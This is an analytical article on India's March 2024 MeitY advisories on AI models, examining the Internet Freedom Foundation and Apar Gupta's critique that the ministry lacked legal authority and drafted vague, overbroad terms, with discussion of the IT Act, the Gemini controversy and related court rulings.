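# The Internet Freedom Foundation's critique of India's March 2024 AI advisory

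## The two advisories and the law they invoked

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online companies a two-page letter about artificial intelligence. The ministry uses such letters, which it calls advisories, to tell companies what it expects of them, but whether they are binding is disputed. In this one, it told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India. On 15 March, it replaced the letter with one that did not require permission.

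Apar Gupta, an advocate and co-founder of the New Delhi digital rights organisation Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), objected that the ministry had no legal power to issue such an advisory and that the advisory's terms were vague and too broad. Gupta thought that dropping the permission requirement did not fix the legal problem.

Gupta made the case personally rather than on IFF's behalf, on the social network X and in an article for The Hindu signed as an advocate. Prateek Waghre headed IFF that spring, and Waghre's criticisms in the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* are mainly about the older rules the ministry relied on. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Parliamentarian's Guide to Digital Rights* (2024), which covers subjects such as data breaches and the blocking of apps and websites, came out before the March advisories. A year after them, the Internet Freedom Foundation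 (2025) published its own response to MeitY's draft guidelines on AI governance.

### Intermediaries, safe harbour and Rule 3(1)(b)

MeitY's powers over online services come from the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). The Act's most important term here is "intermediary", which means anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record for somebody else, or provides a service relating to that record. The definition in section 2(w), reprinted in Amnesty International (2026), includes telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes.

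Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what their users post. One condition of this protection is due diligence. The government set out the due diligence duties in the Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules), which it made under the Act and had amended twice by early 2024. An intermediary that neglects these duties loses the safe harbour and becomes answerable for the content under any other applicable law, including criminal law. The IT Rules also define a class of "significant" social media intermediaries. *MEITY Advisory on AI Tools and Intermediaries* (Tripathy, 2024) puts the threshold at five million registered users in India.

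The ministry repeatedly invoked Rule 3(1)(b). Lexplosion, a compliance firm, reproduces the rule as it stood in March 2024. It required an intermediary to tell its users what they could not post, and to make "reasonable efforts by itself, and to cause the users" not to post it. The rule listed eleven kinds of prohibited content, including obscene material, content harmful to a child, impersonation, misinformation that someone spreads knowingly, threats to the unity or security of India, and anything that violates any law in force.

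The rule therefore requires platforms to give notice and make reasonable efforts, but it does not require those efforts to succeed. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, described it more firmly in a written answer to the upper house of parliament, MeitY's *Misuse of Advance Technologies* (2024). He said that Rule 3(1)(b) "prohibits eleven types of content on the Indian Internet" and that platforms must ensure their users do not share any of it.

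### From deepfakes to Gemini

The March letters were the third and fourth in a series that began with deepfakes, fabricated images, audio or video of real people. Fox Mandal's *MeitY Asks Social Media Intermediaries to Identify Deepfakes* dates the press release on the first advisory to 7 November 2023. MeitY told significant social media intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to identify deepfakes and to remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to the wording in Indian Bureaucracy's *Centre issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation & deepfakes*. (Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, gives the limit as 24 hours.)

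Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes on 17 November. Chandrasekhar then held two rounds of talks with the companies, according to The Week's *Comply with IT rules* (2023). In December the ministry wrote again, this time to all intermediaries. It did not release the full letter to the press, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023).

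The December letter is dated 26 December in the ministry's own papers. Chandrasekhar gave that date to parliament on 2 February 2024 and again a week later in a second answer (MeitY, 2024). The 1 March advisory also cites it. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, incorrectly gives 23 December.

Chandrasekhar's first answer lists what the December letter contained. Platforms were to remind users what content was prohibited at registration and at every login, warn them of criminal penalties, and find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. Some of this went beyond the rules that the letter was meant to restate. By Tripathy's account, the IT Rules require platforms to remind users at least once a year, not at every login, that they can lose access for breaking the terms. Chandrasekhar also called the items "directions" and told parliament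 that an intermediary that failed to meet the duties would automatically lose its safe harbour.

In February 2024 a post on X showed how Google's chatbot, Gemini, had answered the question of whether Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", and cited the ruling party's Hindu nationalist ideology and its treatment of dissent and of religious minorities. It had reportedly given no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump. On 23 February Chandrasekhar replied on X that these were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" and of several provisions of criminal law, in a post that Scroll's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* reprints. Google responded that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics.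 Chandrasekhar answered that platforms were not exempt from the law.

Rule 3(1)(b) was an awkward fit for the charge because it mostly concerns what users post, and no user had written Gemini's reply. The ministry could point to the words "by itself", which can be read as covering what a company displays on its own account, but an intermediary is by definition someone who handles records for another person. The Wire, an Indian news site, wrote that Chandrasekhar had not explained how a statement about what some experts think could break the rule. At this stage, Gupta asked whether a government minister should have the power to block websites and censor content at all, or whether that power belonged with an autonomous body outside the ministry.

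### Two weeks in March

The ministry issued its AI advisory a week after Chandrasekhar's post, with a general election due to start on 19 April. Rediff's *AI Advisory*, a news agency report, described the advisory as coming directly after the Gemini controversy. Google had just conceded that its chatbot was not always reliable, and the ministry, perhaps coincidentally, used "unreliable" as one of its two words for the models that needed permission.

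Sandip Chatterjee, head of the ministry's cyber law group, signed the letter. MeitY opens *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) by presenting it as a continuation of the December advisory, then complains that intermediaries are failing in their due diligence. The ministry did not put the letter on its website. Lawyers consulted for DataGuidance's *MeitY issues advisory on AI* (2024) noted on 12 March that it was still missing, eleven days into the fifteen-day period companies had to report back.

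The public instead had Chandrasekhar's commentary, which shifted. On 2 March he seemed to describe licensing when he told reporters that India was moving to a regime in which "a lot of rigour is needed before a product is launched", and compared AI with cars and microprocessors. On 4 March he posted on X that the permission requirement was only for large platforms and "will not apply to startups", and that seeking permission, labelling and disclosure amounted to an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. Sinha describes another post from that day, in which Chandrasekhar said that companies putting "undertested" AI on the public internet could protect themselves from legal liability by asking permission first.

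Also on 4 March, Chandrasekhar's senior colleague Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for IT, told the press that the advisory was not binding and was meant for social media companies. Gupta replied to Chandrasekhar the same day and asked which statute or legal power the advisory rested on.

The ministry issued the replacement on the evening of Friday 15 March. Under the first letter, companies' reports were due on the 16th.

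### The two texts compared

A full transcription of the first advisory is circulating. For the second, Deccan Herald (2024) quotes the labelling clause, and Udayavani, another newspaper, quotes part of the clause on synthetic content. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, covers the rest of the second advisory clause by clause.

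| Matter | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | All intermediaries and platforms | The same |
| Unlawful content | Ensure that AI tools do not permit users to post content listed in Rule 3(1)(b) or to violate the IT Act | The same, with "other laws in force" added |
| Bias and elections | Ensure that systems permit no bias or discrimination and do not threaten the integrity of the electoral process | Kept |
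| Permission | "Explicit permission of the Government of India" for "under-testing / unreliable" models | Dropped |
| Labels for unreliable output | Label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of output before deployment | Kept, now for "under-tested/unreliable" models and "further development on such models" |
| Consent pop-up | Optional | Optional, "or equivalent mechanism" |
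| Terms of service | Tell users what follows from dealing in unlawful content | Kept |
| Synthetic content | Label or permanent metadata to identify the intermediary, the user and the "creator or first originator" | Label or metadata to show that the content came from the intermediary's systems, and to identify any user or computer that later changes it |
| Penalties | Warning of prosecution for breach of the IT Act or IT Rules | Kept |
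| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Start of compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

The only two duties that disappeared were to get permission before a launch and to submit a report after the letter. These were also the two that would have required companies to deal directly with the ministry.

The second advisory changed the labelling clause to cover "under-tested" models, meaning those that have not had enough testing, instead of models "under testing", meaning those still being tested. The new wording may exclude a trial version that engineers have examined for a year, and it covers a finished product rushed to market, which the old wording might not have. Chandrasekhar had already used both senses in his posts of 4 March, and much of the press used "under-tested" for both advisories, so the ministry may have thought it was only tidying the wording. It defined neither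 term. It also replaced the odd phrase "users on the Indian Internet" with "users in India", and extended the clause to models that developers build on top of an unreliable one.

The first letter tied the clause on unlawful content to Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act, and the second extended it to other laws in force. This broadened the clause less than the wording suggests, because the last of the eleven items in Rule 3(1)(b) already covers content that violates any law. Both letters did change the standard. The rule requires reasonable efforts, but the ministry wrote that companies must "ensure" their AI tools do not permit such content.

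The summaries conflict on whether the second advisory kept the duty to identify the first originator of a deepfake. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* and JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* include the duty. The passage in Udayavani, the account by AZB & Partners and the point-by-point summary by IPRMENTLAW, a media law site, omit it. The second group is probably right, because Lexplosion's list repeats its own summary of the first advisory almost word for word, including the superseded term "under-testing". If the duty was dropped, it was a real retreat, since the March 1 clause applied to any intermediary and any potential misinformation. Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules, as Chandrasekhar had described it to parliament, requires only significant social media intermediaries to trace a first originator, and only for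 grave matters such as state security, public order and sexual offences.

The penalties were in substance the same in both letters. Each threatened prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal laws, although IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* describes this as an expansion in the second letter. In both, the ministry threatened prosecution for breaching the Act and the Rules, not for disregarding the letter itself. The March 1 letter therefore specified no penalty for a company that launched an "unreliable" model without seeking permission but broke no existing rule.

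As AZB & Partners point out, the 15 March advisory also omitted the assurances that Chandrasekhar and Vaishnaw had given on 4 March. JSA describes it as extending the duties from "significant/large" platforms to everyone, but MeitY had addressed the first advisory to "all intermediaries / platforms" too, and only the ministers' statements had narrowed its scope. Under the new wording, a start-up that counted as an intermediary had the same duties as Google. It also remained subject to the December advisory, which the ministry left in place.

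## Did the ministry have the power to issue the advisory?

On 4 March Gupta asked which law the advisory rested on. The advisory cited the IT Act and Rule 3(1)(b) for duties that platforms already had. Two days later, Sinha pointed out that it cited no provision allowing the government to demand approval before a launch. The ministry can write to companies, but it probably could not require them to ask permission, and ministers' replies do not show that it had that power.

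### What an advisory is

An advisory is a letter in which a government department explains how it interprets the law or what it would like people outside government to do. IAPP and datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, both describe advisories as generally not binding. Binding instruments must meet formal requirements, most of which Parliament set out in *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000).

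| Instrument | Who makes it | Formalities | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | A vote in both Houses and the president's assent | The penalties in the statute |
| Rule under section 87 | The central government | Publication in the official gazette, then 30 days before each House; the two Houses can agree to change or annul it | For the IT Rules, loss of safe harbour |
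| Blocking order under section 69A | The central government or an officer it has authorised | Written reasons and one of a short list of grounds, such as state security or public order | Up to seven years in prison and a fine |
| Reminder of existing law | Any official | None | Nothing beyond what the existing law provides |
| Advisory | Here, the head of MeitY's cyber law group | None | Disputed |

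An official needs no special power to send a letter that only reminds platforms of the Rules. But if the letter adds a requirement, a platform that ignores that requirement has broken no rule, even though the ministry has said the platform must comply as a matter of due diligence.

The ministry did have one power over AI models. Section 69A covers any information on a computer, and the Act defines information to include software, so the government could presumably order a chatbot blocked, as it did with TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. But it would have to record its reasons and rely on one of the listed grounds, which do not include unreliability or bias. Under the March 1 advisory, a company had to ask the ministry for permission first, and the ministry did not have to give reasons for refusing.

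### Gupta's argument

Gupta's article in The Hindu that March made a legal argument with four premises:

1. The IT Act neither defines advisories nor provides for them.
2. MeitY has no residual powers, meaning a general authority to do what its job requires beyond the powers that a statute lists. India's securities regulator, SEBI, does have them.
3. The permission requirement amounts to a licensing scheme, which appears in neither the Act nor the Rules.
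4. Companies comply with advisories anyway, because refusing is risky.

If the ministry had no authority, a company could in theory ignore the advisory, but companies don't because of the risk. Like Gupta, a writer in The Quint doubted the advisory's legality and thought it might be ultra vires the IT Act, meaning beyond the powers the Act confers.

The claim about advisories is nearly right. The Act does not define the word, but section 70B provides for advisories on information security from CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team. On balance, this exception weakens the ministry's case. The same section lets CERT-In give directions, and Parliament made disobeying them a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but it attached no penalty to ignoring a CERT-In advisory. So even an agency with an express power to issue advisories has to use a different instrument to compel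 someone.

The comparison with SEBI is also sound. The SEBI Act of 1992 requires the regulator to protect investors "by such measures as it thinks fit", and SEBI runs much of the securities market by circular. MeitY has no power that open-ended. Section 83 of the IT Act lets the central government give directions, but only to state governments. Section 86 let it fill gaps in the Act by order, but that power expired two years after the Act came into force. That leaves section 87, which lets the government make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act". This power is broad, but the government must publish the rules in the gazette and lay them before Parliament.

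Gupta could have taken the licensing argument further, because the IT Act does contain a licensing scheme. Companies that issue electronic signature certificates need a licence under section 24, and Parliament provided for an application form, a fee, renewals and an official to supervise the companies. The Act defines "licence" to mean only that licence. In the March 1 advisory, the ministry called for "explicit permission" but described no procedure for getting it.

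Sinha likens the advisory to a draft national encryption policy of 2015, which the government withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer. The advisory had a weaker legal basis than that draft, because section 84A of the Act expressly lets the government prescribe methods of encryption and no similar section covers AI models.

Rule 6 in the Government of India's *IT Rules 2021* (2021) also lets the ministry extend the heavier duties of significant social media intermediaries to a smaller one, if its service creates a material risk of certain serious harms. The ministry must do this by an order with written reasons. It did not invoke Rule 6 on 1 March, when it wanted intermediaries of any size to make the first originator of a deepfake identifiable.

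### Waghre on bias

Waghre, IFF's head at the time, pointed to a similar gap in the law. Chandrasekhar had accused Google of breaking the law with Gemini's answer about Modi. Asked how the answer could have done so, Waghre told Scroll.in, for *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*, that "the IT Rules don't say anything about bias". The point applies equally to the clause in both March advisories that told platforms to permit no bias in their AI systems.

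Taken literally, the remark goes slightly too far. Rule 4(4) requires significant social media intermediaries to review the automated tools they use to look for child abuse material and similar content, including those tools' propensity for bias. Rule 3(1)(b) also covers some content that most people would call biased, such as racially objectionable material. But neither rule contains a general duty to keep an AI system free of bias, which is what the ministry asked for. The ministry had already assumed such a duty in November 2023, when Chandrasekhar said that bias in AI platforms violated the 2021 Rules after Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, described the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable.

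Waghre accepted that the government could amend the Rules to prohibit bias, but asked how anyone would detect it. The ministry had already amended the Rules in October 2022 and April 2023. It is less clear whether a rule against bias would be valid, because rules must carry out the provisions of the Act, and the Act does not obviously deal with bias either.

### The government's replies

Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was only advice to companies putting poorly tested AI on the public internet. If that is right, the ministry needed no statutory power to issue it, and a company could decline to ask permission without consequences. But the ministry told platforms to comply immediately and to report back, and Chandrasekhar had already called the contents of the December advisory "directions".

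The government gave a different answer on 29 November 2024, in reply to a question from Iranna Kadadi, a member of the upper house, about what it was doing about deepfakes. Jitin Prasada, who had succeeded Chandrasekhar as junior minister, said in MeitY's *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024) that the ministry had sent platforms advisories on AI models from time to time, and that "these advisories were issued under" the IT Rules.

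Prasada's statement is the closest the government has come to offering a legal basis, but it falls well short of one. Prasada did not give a rule number. The Rules are delegated law, made by the government under powers granted by Parliament, so a further instrument "under" them needs a rule that allows for it. Rule 6 is one such rule, and it requires a reasoned order. Perhaps Prasada meant only that the advisories were about the Rules, which would make them reminders again. Kadadi had not asked about legal authority, and the permission requirement had been gone for eight months, so it would be unfair to read the statement as a considered defence of that requirement.

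A better argument for the ministry starts from section 79(2)(c) of the Act, which Prasada did not cite. An intermediary must observe due diligence and "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe in this behalf" to keep its safe harbour, and an advisory looks much like a guideline.

The problem is the word "prescribe". The Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules made under the Act, and section 87(2)(zg) lists these same guidelines among the subjects for rules. The government itself followed that reading when it made the *Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (Government of India, 2011), the predecessor of today's Rules, expressly under sections 87(2)(zg) and 79(2), and published them in the gazette. A lawyer for the ministry could argue that the Act defines "prescribed" rather than "prescribe", or that under section 87 rules "may" deal with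 guidelines, which leaves room for other methods. Neither argument looks strong, because if a court accepted them, the ministry could bypass the gazette and Parliament whenever it liked.

The ministry has a stronger argument from the words "due diligence". The Act does not define them, so a court deciding whether a platform had been diligent might treat an advisory as evidence of what a careful platform would have done. An opponent could then cite the advisory against a company that had ignored its clause on labelling. This argument is plausible for labels, which warn users, but much less plausible for the requirement to seek permission, because an official's approval does not make a model's output more accurate or lawful. The IT Rules also already set out what due diligence consists of, and they withdraw the safe harbour from an intermediary that "fails to observe these rules", with no mention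 of advisories.

### Advice that doubles as insurance

Chandrasekhar described the advisory as advice, but he also presented permission as insurance against liability. Sinha saw that these positions conflict, because an advisory that merely repeats existing law cannot create a new protection. Sinha also asked which legal provision let the government offer such protection to platforms that were supposedly breaking the law.

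It is hard to think of a law that would make MeitY's permission a defence in court. Section 79 sets the conditions for safe harbour, and a letter from MeitY is not among them. The ministry had no power to provide the insurance against lawsuits that Chandrasekhar was offering. If a company obtained permission and its chatbot then defamed somebody, the victim could still sue, and the judge would apply the law of defamation and section 79 as they stand. At most, the company could show the permission as a sign of good faith.

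Permission could have had legal value only if the ministry had made it a condition of safe harbour, so that only platforms with permission were protected. Such a condition would be a guideline under section 79(2)(c), which requires a rule. Without a rule, the ministry could give only harmless advice. Sinha also asked why, if permission was a protection, Chandrasekhar had said that start-ups were outside the scheme. They would presumably have wanted the protection more than Google did.

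### Why companies comply anyway

A company might still decide to do as the ministry asked. According to datenschutz notizen, the March 1 letter went to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google (including YouTube), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft (including LinkedIn) and ShareChat. These are large services that carry other people's posts, so they would lose a great deal if they lost their safe harbour. They also cannot find out in advance whether they still have it, because the question comes up when somebody sues or prosecutes over a particular post, and by then it is too late to ask for permission.

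Individual employees can be liable as well. Under section 85 of the Act, when a company breaks the Act or a rule, direction or order made under it, the people in charge of its business are guilty too, unless they can prove that they did not know about the breach or took all due care to prevent it. An advisory that no provision authorises is not a "direction made under" the Act, but few managers in India would want to have to establish that themselves.

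Legal advice probably added to the pressure to comply. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan said the 15 March letter "expanded the scope of the due diligence" that intermediaries must carry out. Gupta argues that a letter cannot do this, but a client who read the firm's note would have started complying.

Figures on compliance with advisories are lacking, and the nearest evidence is about government requests to remove content. LexisNexis reports in *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* that X Corp, which runs the social network X, told a court it had received 29,118 such requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641, or 91.49%. X was suing the government over such requests at the time, so its rate suggests that even an unusually combative company mostly does what officials ask. But many of the requests may have been lawful,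 and X gave the figure to show that it was law-abiding. The figure is therefore weak support for Gupta's premise, though the premise is plausible without it.

### Law and executive instructions

Gupta's premises concern the IT Act, but Indian constitutional law also has a rule against governing by letter. Article 19 gives citizens freedom of speech and the freedom to carry on a trade, and the state may restrict them only by "law", on listed grounds. The Supreme Court considered what counts as law in Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh (1962). Singh had been accused of armed robbery and released for lack of evidence. Police put him under surveillance and visited his house at night, following the state's police regulations. The Court found that the relevant regulations had no statutory basis and were merely instructions from the executive to its own officers. They were therefore not "law"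 and could not justify interfering with a fundamental right, so the night visits had to stop.

In Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala (1986), the Court applied the same rule to speech. A school had expelled three Jehovah's Witness children who stood for the national anthem but would not sing it. The education department relied on two circulars. The Court held that circulars without a statutory basis could not restrict freedom of expression. A MeitY advisory closely resembles those circulars.

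The government has a good reply in the same line of cases. In Kharak Singh the majority upheld the other forms of surveillance because it thought they infringed no fundamental right. (In 2017 the Court rejected that judgment's narrow view of privacy, but not its point about executive instructions.) And in Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab (1955) the Court held that a government does not need a statute for everything it does, as long as it does not encroach on private rights. The constitutional argument therefore depends on whether the advisory compelled anyone, because the ministry was free to send it if it really was just advice.

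Who brings the case also matters, because Article 19 guarantees freedom of speech only for citizens. This would be an obstacle for Google but not for an Indian developer or user. The argument that MeitY exceeded its powers under the IT Act does not depend on Article 19.

### The X Corp ruling

In 2025 a court took a wider view of what the executive can do under section 79. The case was about the Sahyog portal, a government website officials use to send takedown notices to intermediaries. They rely on section 79(3)(b), under which an intermediary loses its safe harbour for unlawful content that it does not promptly remove after the government notifies it. Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules contains the matching duty. X Corp argued that section 79(3)(b) only describes when protection ends, and that the power to order removal comes solely from section 69A, with its designated officer and procedural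 safeguards. The government defended the portal as a tool for coordinating action against unlawful content, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court ruled against X in a 351-page judgment on 24 September 2025. According to LiveLaw's *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* (2026), he treated section 79(3)(b) as an independent source of power. He also held that a foreign company could not invoke the Constitution's guarantee of free speech. Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey report in *Due Diligence over Due Process?* that he found Rule 3(1)(d) to be a valid due diligence obligation, neither ultra vires nor vague. In The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal*, a columnist complained that he had upheld broad executive power "while paying lip service"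 to the constitutional limits on restricting speech.

X and Gupta both argue that a condition of safe harbour does not give officials the power to issue orders. Nagaprasanna rejected that argument for section 79(3)(b). The ministry could try to extend the ruling by arguing that section 79(2)(c) likewise gives it the power to issue advisories.

The Karnataka ruling would be difficult to extend to the permission requirement. Section 79(3)(b) expressly mentions notification by the government, and Rule 3(1)(d) is a formal rule published in the gazette. Takedown notices also concern particular material that is already online and allegedly unlawful. The permission requirement had no comparable wording in the Act and no rule to support it, and it applied to models that had not yet produced anything. Someone could therefore accept the whole Karnataka ruling and still agree with Gupta about permission.

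The ruling may not last. X appealed, and in March 2026 a two-judge bench of the same court admitted the appeal. The central government then asked the Supreme Court to take over this and three related cases. On 22 July the Supreme Court stayed all four while it considers the request, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). The Bombay High Court, which had two of the four cases, has since adjourned them indefinitely, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. Nagaprasanna's judgment remains in force while X's appeal is stayed.

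## Vague terms and wide reach

Gupta's second objection would stand even if Parliament had given MeitY full power over AI models. Gupta noted in The Hindu that the Act, the Rules and the advisory all leave the advisory's key terms undefined. The exemption for start-ups, announced in a social media post, was undefined too. The objection covers two faults, vagueness and overbreadth, though commentators often treat it as one complaint about loose drafting.

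### Two different faults

A rule is vague if people cannot tell what it requires of them, and overbroad if it covers a lot of lawful conduct besides the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a ban on wheels in a park is clear but overbroad, because it also keeps out prams.

The leading Indian case on vague terms and wide reach is Shreya Singhal v. Union of India (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the IT Act. That section made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or "menacing" messages by computer, or false ones meant to cause annoyance. Police had used it to arrest two young women, one for a Facebook post complaining that Mumbai had shut down for a politician's funeral and the other for liking the post.

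On vagueness, the Court asked whether the section set reasonable standards for guilt and gave clear guidance to citizens, officials and judges. It noted that English judges applying similar words to the same facts had reached opposite conclusions. On overbreadth, the Court asked how much protected speech the section covered. It found that the section could cover almost any opinion on any subject, so people would keep quiet for fear of prosecution, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

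Neither test fits the March 1 advisory exactly. Section 66A carried up to three years in prison, but the ministry attached no penalty of its own to launching a model without permission. The overbreadth ruling concerned speech, and much software is not obviously speech. For businesses, a closer precedent is Chintaman Rao v. State of Madhya Pradesh (1950). The state had banned everyone in certain villages from making hand-rolled cigarettes during the farming season, to secure labour for the fields. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it also applied to people who could not do farm work.

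### The disputed phrases

"Under-testing" is the clearest example of vagueness, because lawyers interpreted it in nearly opposite ways. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, took it to mean a "trial/pilot version". Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* used the word "un-tested", and IAPP read it the same way. Khaitan & Co added that the ministry still had to clarify the "testing threshold".

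The slash in "under-testing / unreliable" caused more confusion. Khaitan & Co replaced it with "and", which would limit the clause to models that met both conditions. NDTV described the requirement as applying to models "under testing" and left out unreliability. The business news site Inc42 described it more broadly, saying that platforms had needed approval before launching any AI product in India.

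The word "unreliable" gives Inc42's version some support, even though that version looks careless. In the same clause, the ministry told companies to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of a model's output. If unreliability is inherent in AI output, every model is unreliable and needs permission. On that reading, the word is clear enough but far too broad. If the ministry meant only models that are less reliable than usual, the requirement has a sensible reach, but nobody can say where it ends. A critic can fairly call "unreliable" too broad or too vague, but can't make both complaints at full strength, because each depends on a different reading.

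"Bias" has a similar problem. In a single clause, the ministry told platforms to ensure that their computers allowed no "bias or discrimination" and posed no threat to elections. Khaitan & Co read this as a clause about elections that covers bias only if it affects the vote. The clause can be read that way, but it can also be read as a ban on all bias. Such a ban would be overbroad because it would cover harmless biases, such as a search engine's preference for recent pages or pages in the user's language. It would also be vague because people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer to a political question.

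The remaining phrases matter less, and some of the criticism of them is weak.

| Phrase | Vague? | Overbroad? |
|---|---|---|
| "Indian Internet" | Slightly; it has no legal definition, but most people would take it to mean users in India | Perhaps, because it seems to include any foreign service that someone in India can open |
| "Threaten the integrity of the electoral process" | At the edges; a false polling date is clearly a threat, a misleading summary of a manifesto may not be | Less than the other phrases, because the harm is real and fairly specific |
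| "Algorithm(s)" | Only in its grammar, since "Artificial Intelligence" may or may not qualify it | Yes; an algorithm is any step-by-step procedure, so every program contains some |
| "Platforms" | Yes; Khaitan & Co found no definition in the Act or the Rules | Yes, if it means more than "intermediaries" |

IFF shared the ministry's concern that AI could harm elections. It signed SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI*, along with the digital rights group Access Now and about two dozen individuals. The letters raised concerns about generative AI and manipulated media with the Election Commission and companies such as Google.

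### Who had to comply?

Founders criticized the March 1 advisory, and Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity called it a "bad move by India." Chandrasekhar then narrowed its scope with the post exempting start-ups. But the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, observed that the advisory itself did not distinguish between companies by size.

Chandrasekhar did not define "start-up" or adopt the definition that another government department used for its own support scheme, which at the time required a company to be under ten years old with a yearly turnover of no more than ₹100 crore (one billion rupees). He also did not use a consistent term for the companies that remained covered. Khaitan & Co reported "significant platforms", while in a post that Inc42 reprints he advised anyone running a "major platform" to get permission before deploying "error prone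 platforms". The ministry could have cited the class of significant social media intermediaries already defined in the IT Rules.

Exempting companies by size also makes little sense if the advisory was meant to curb unreliable output. The Internet Governance Project gives the example of Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched to the public in February 2024 by the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola. Its answers were full of errors and fabrications, but they attracted much less attention than Gemini's. Krutrim was young enough to be exempt as a start-up, although investors had just valued it at over a billion dollars.

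The ministry's mailing list suggests yet another scope. Inc42 reported that the letter went to eight large services, the same ones that datenschutz notizen named. Google was on the list for Gemini and Microsoft for OpenAI, whose models it offers but does not own. Adobe, which sells AI image tools, did not receive the letter, and neither did the Indian developers Krutrim and Sarvam AI. Inc42's article is about the 15 March letter, so its list may describe that mailing rather than the earlier one. The list is decent evidence of whom the ministry had in mind, but a company left off it could not safely assume it was exempt, because the letter was addressed to everybody.

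The charge against Gemini had already raised the question of whether an AI company is an intermediary. The Internet Governance Project noted that the IT Rules do not expressly include AI models in the definition of an intermediary or a publisher.

More than two years later, the government had still not settled the point. A member of the lower house asked whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether guidelines would separate AI systems that help users reach other people's content from those that generate their own. Prasada, the junior minister, replied on 29 July 2026 that it "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions performed, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). This is legally defensible, because the Act defines intermediaries by what they do, but it does not help a developer who needs to know before launch. A company that is not an intermediary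 escapes the due diligence duties but also has no safe harbour.

Before the March advisories, IFF had already complained about policy made through informal remarks. In January 2024 it wrote to the ministry about the December advisory on deepfakes. According to Digital Watch's *Internet Freedom Foundation raises concerns over Indian IT Ministry's deepfake advisory*, IFF feared arbitrary censorship, found the plans for deepfake regulation unclear, warned against relying only on automated monitoring and asked for a broad public consultation. In its guide for parliamentarians, IFF added that press reports of "informal statements by Ministers and unnamed officials" had caused confusion, and it criticised the ministry for relying on a few closed-door meetings with technology companies. In March, the start-up exemption also came through informal remarks.

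### Five illustrations

The cases below show how the March 1 wording would have worked in practice. Only the one about Gemini actually happened.

Whether a well-tested chatbot that still makes errors needed permission depended on what "unreliable" meant. If any error made a model unreliable, every chatbot needed permission, including this one. If the term covered only unusually bad models, this one probably did not, but the ministry gave no error rate or benchmark that the developer could use to check. The labelling duty made this worse, because a developer that warned users its model was unreliable, as the ministry wanted, had put in writing that the model needed permission.

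A start-up's public beta is the most natural example of a model under testing, because a beta is released so that users can help find its faults. Under the advisory's wording, a start-up that counted as an intermediary or platform needed permission, but according to Chandrasekhar's post it did not. The doubt is more about whether a minister's post can override a ministry's letter than about the model.

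The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it on their own machine. MeitY required permission for the "use" of a model and its "availability" to users, but did not say whether the foreign developer, the website hosting the files or the Indian company that built a product on them had to ask. The hosting site is the most likely intermediary, but its operator may know nothing about how well the model works. A student running a copy on a laptop is not an intermediary, so probably did not need permission, even though the advisory covered "use". The ministry also did not say whether one company's permission would cover everyone else using the same model.

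An email provider's spam filter is usually a machine-learning model that sometimes discards genuine messages and that engineers constantly adjust. Read literally, the clause required the provider to get the government's permission to use it. MeitY surely didn't intend this, so the filter is a good example of overbreadth. Rule 4(4) also tells large social networks to try to use automated tools against child abuse material. Those tools make mistakes too, so a network would have needed the government's permission to use software that the government's own Rules encourage.

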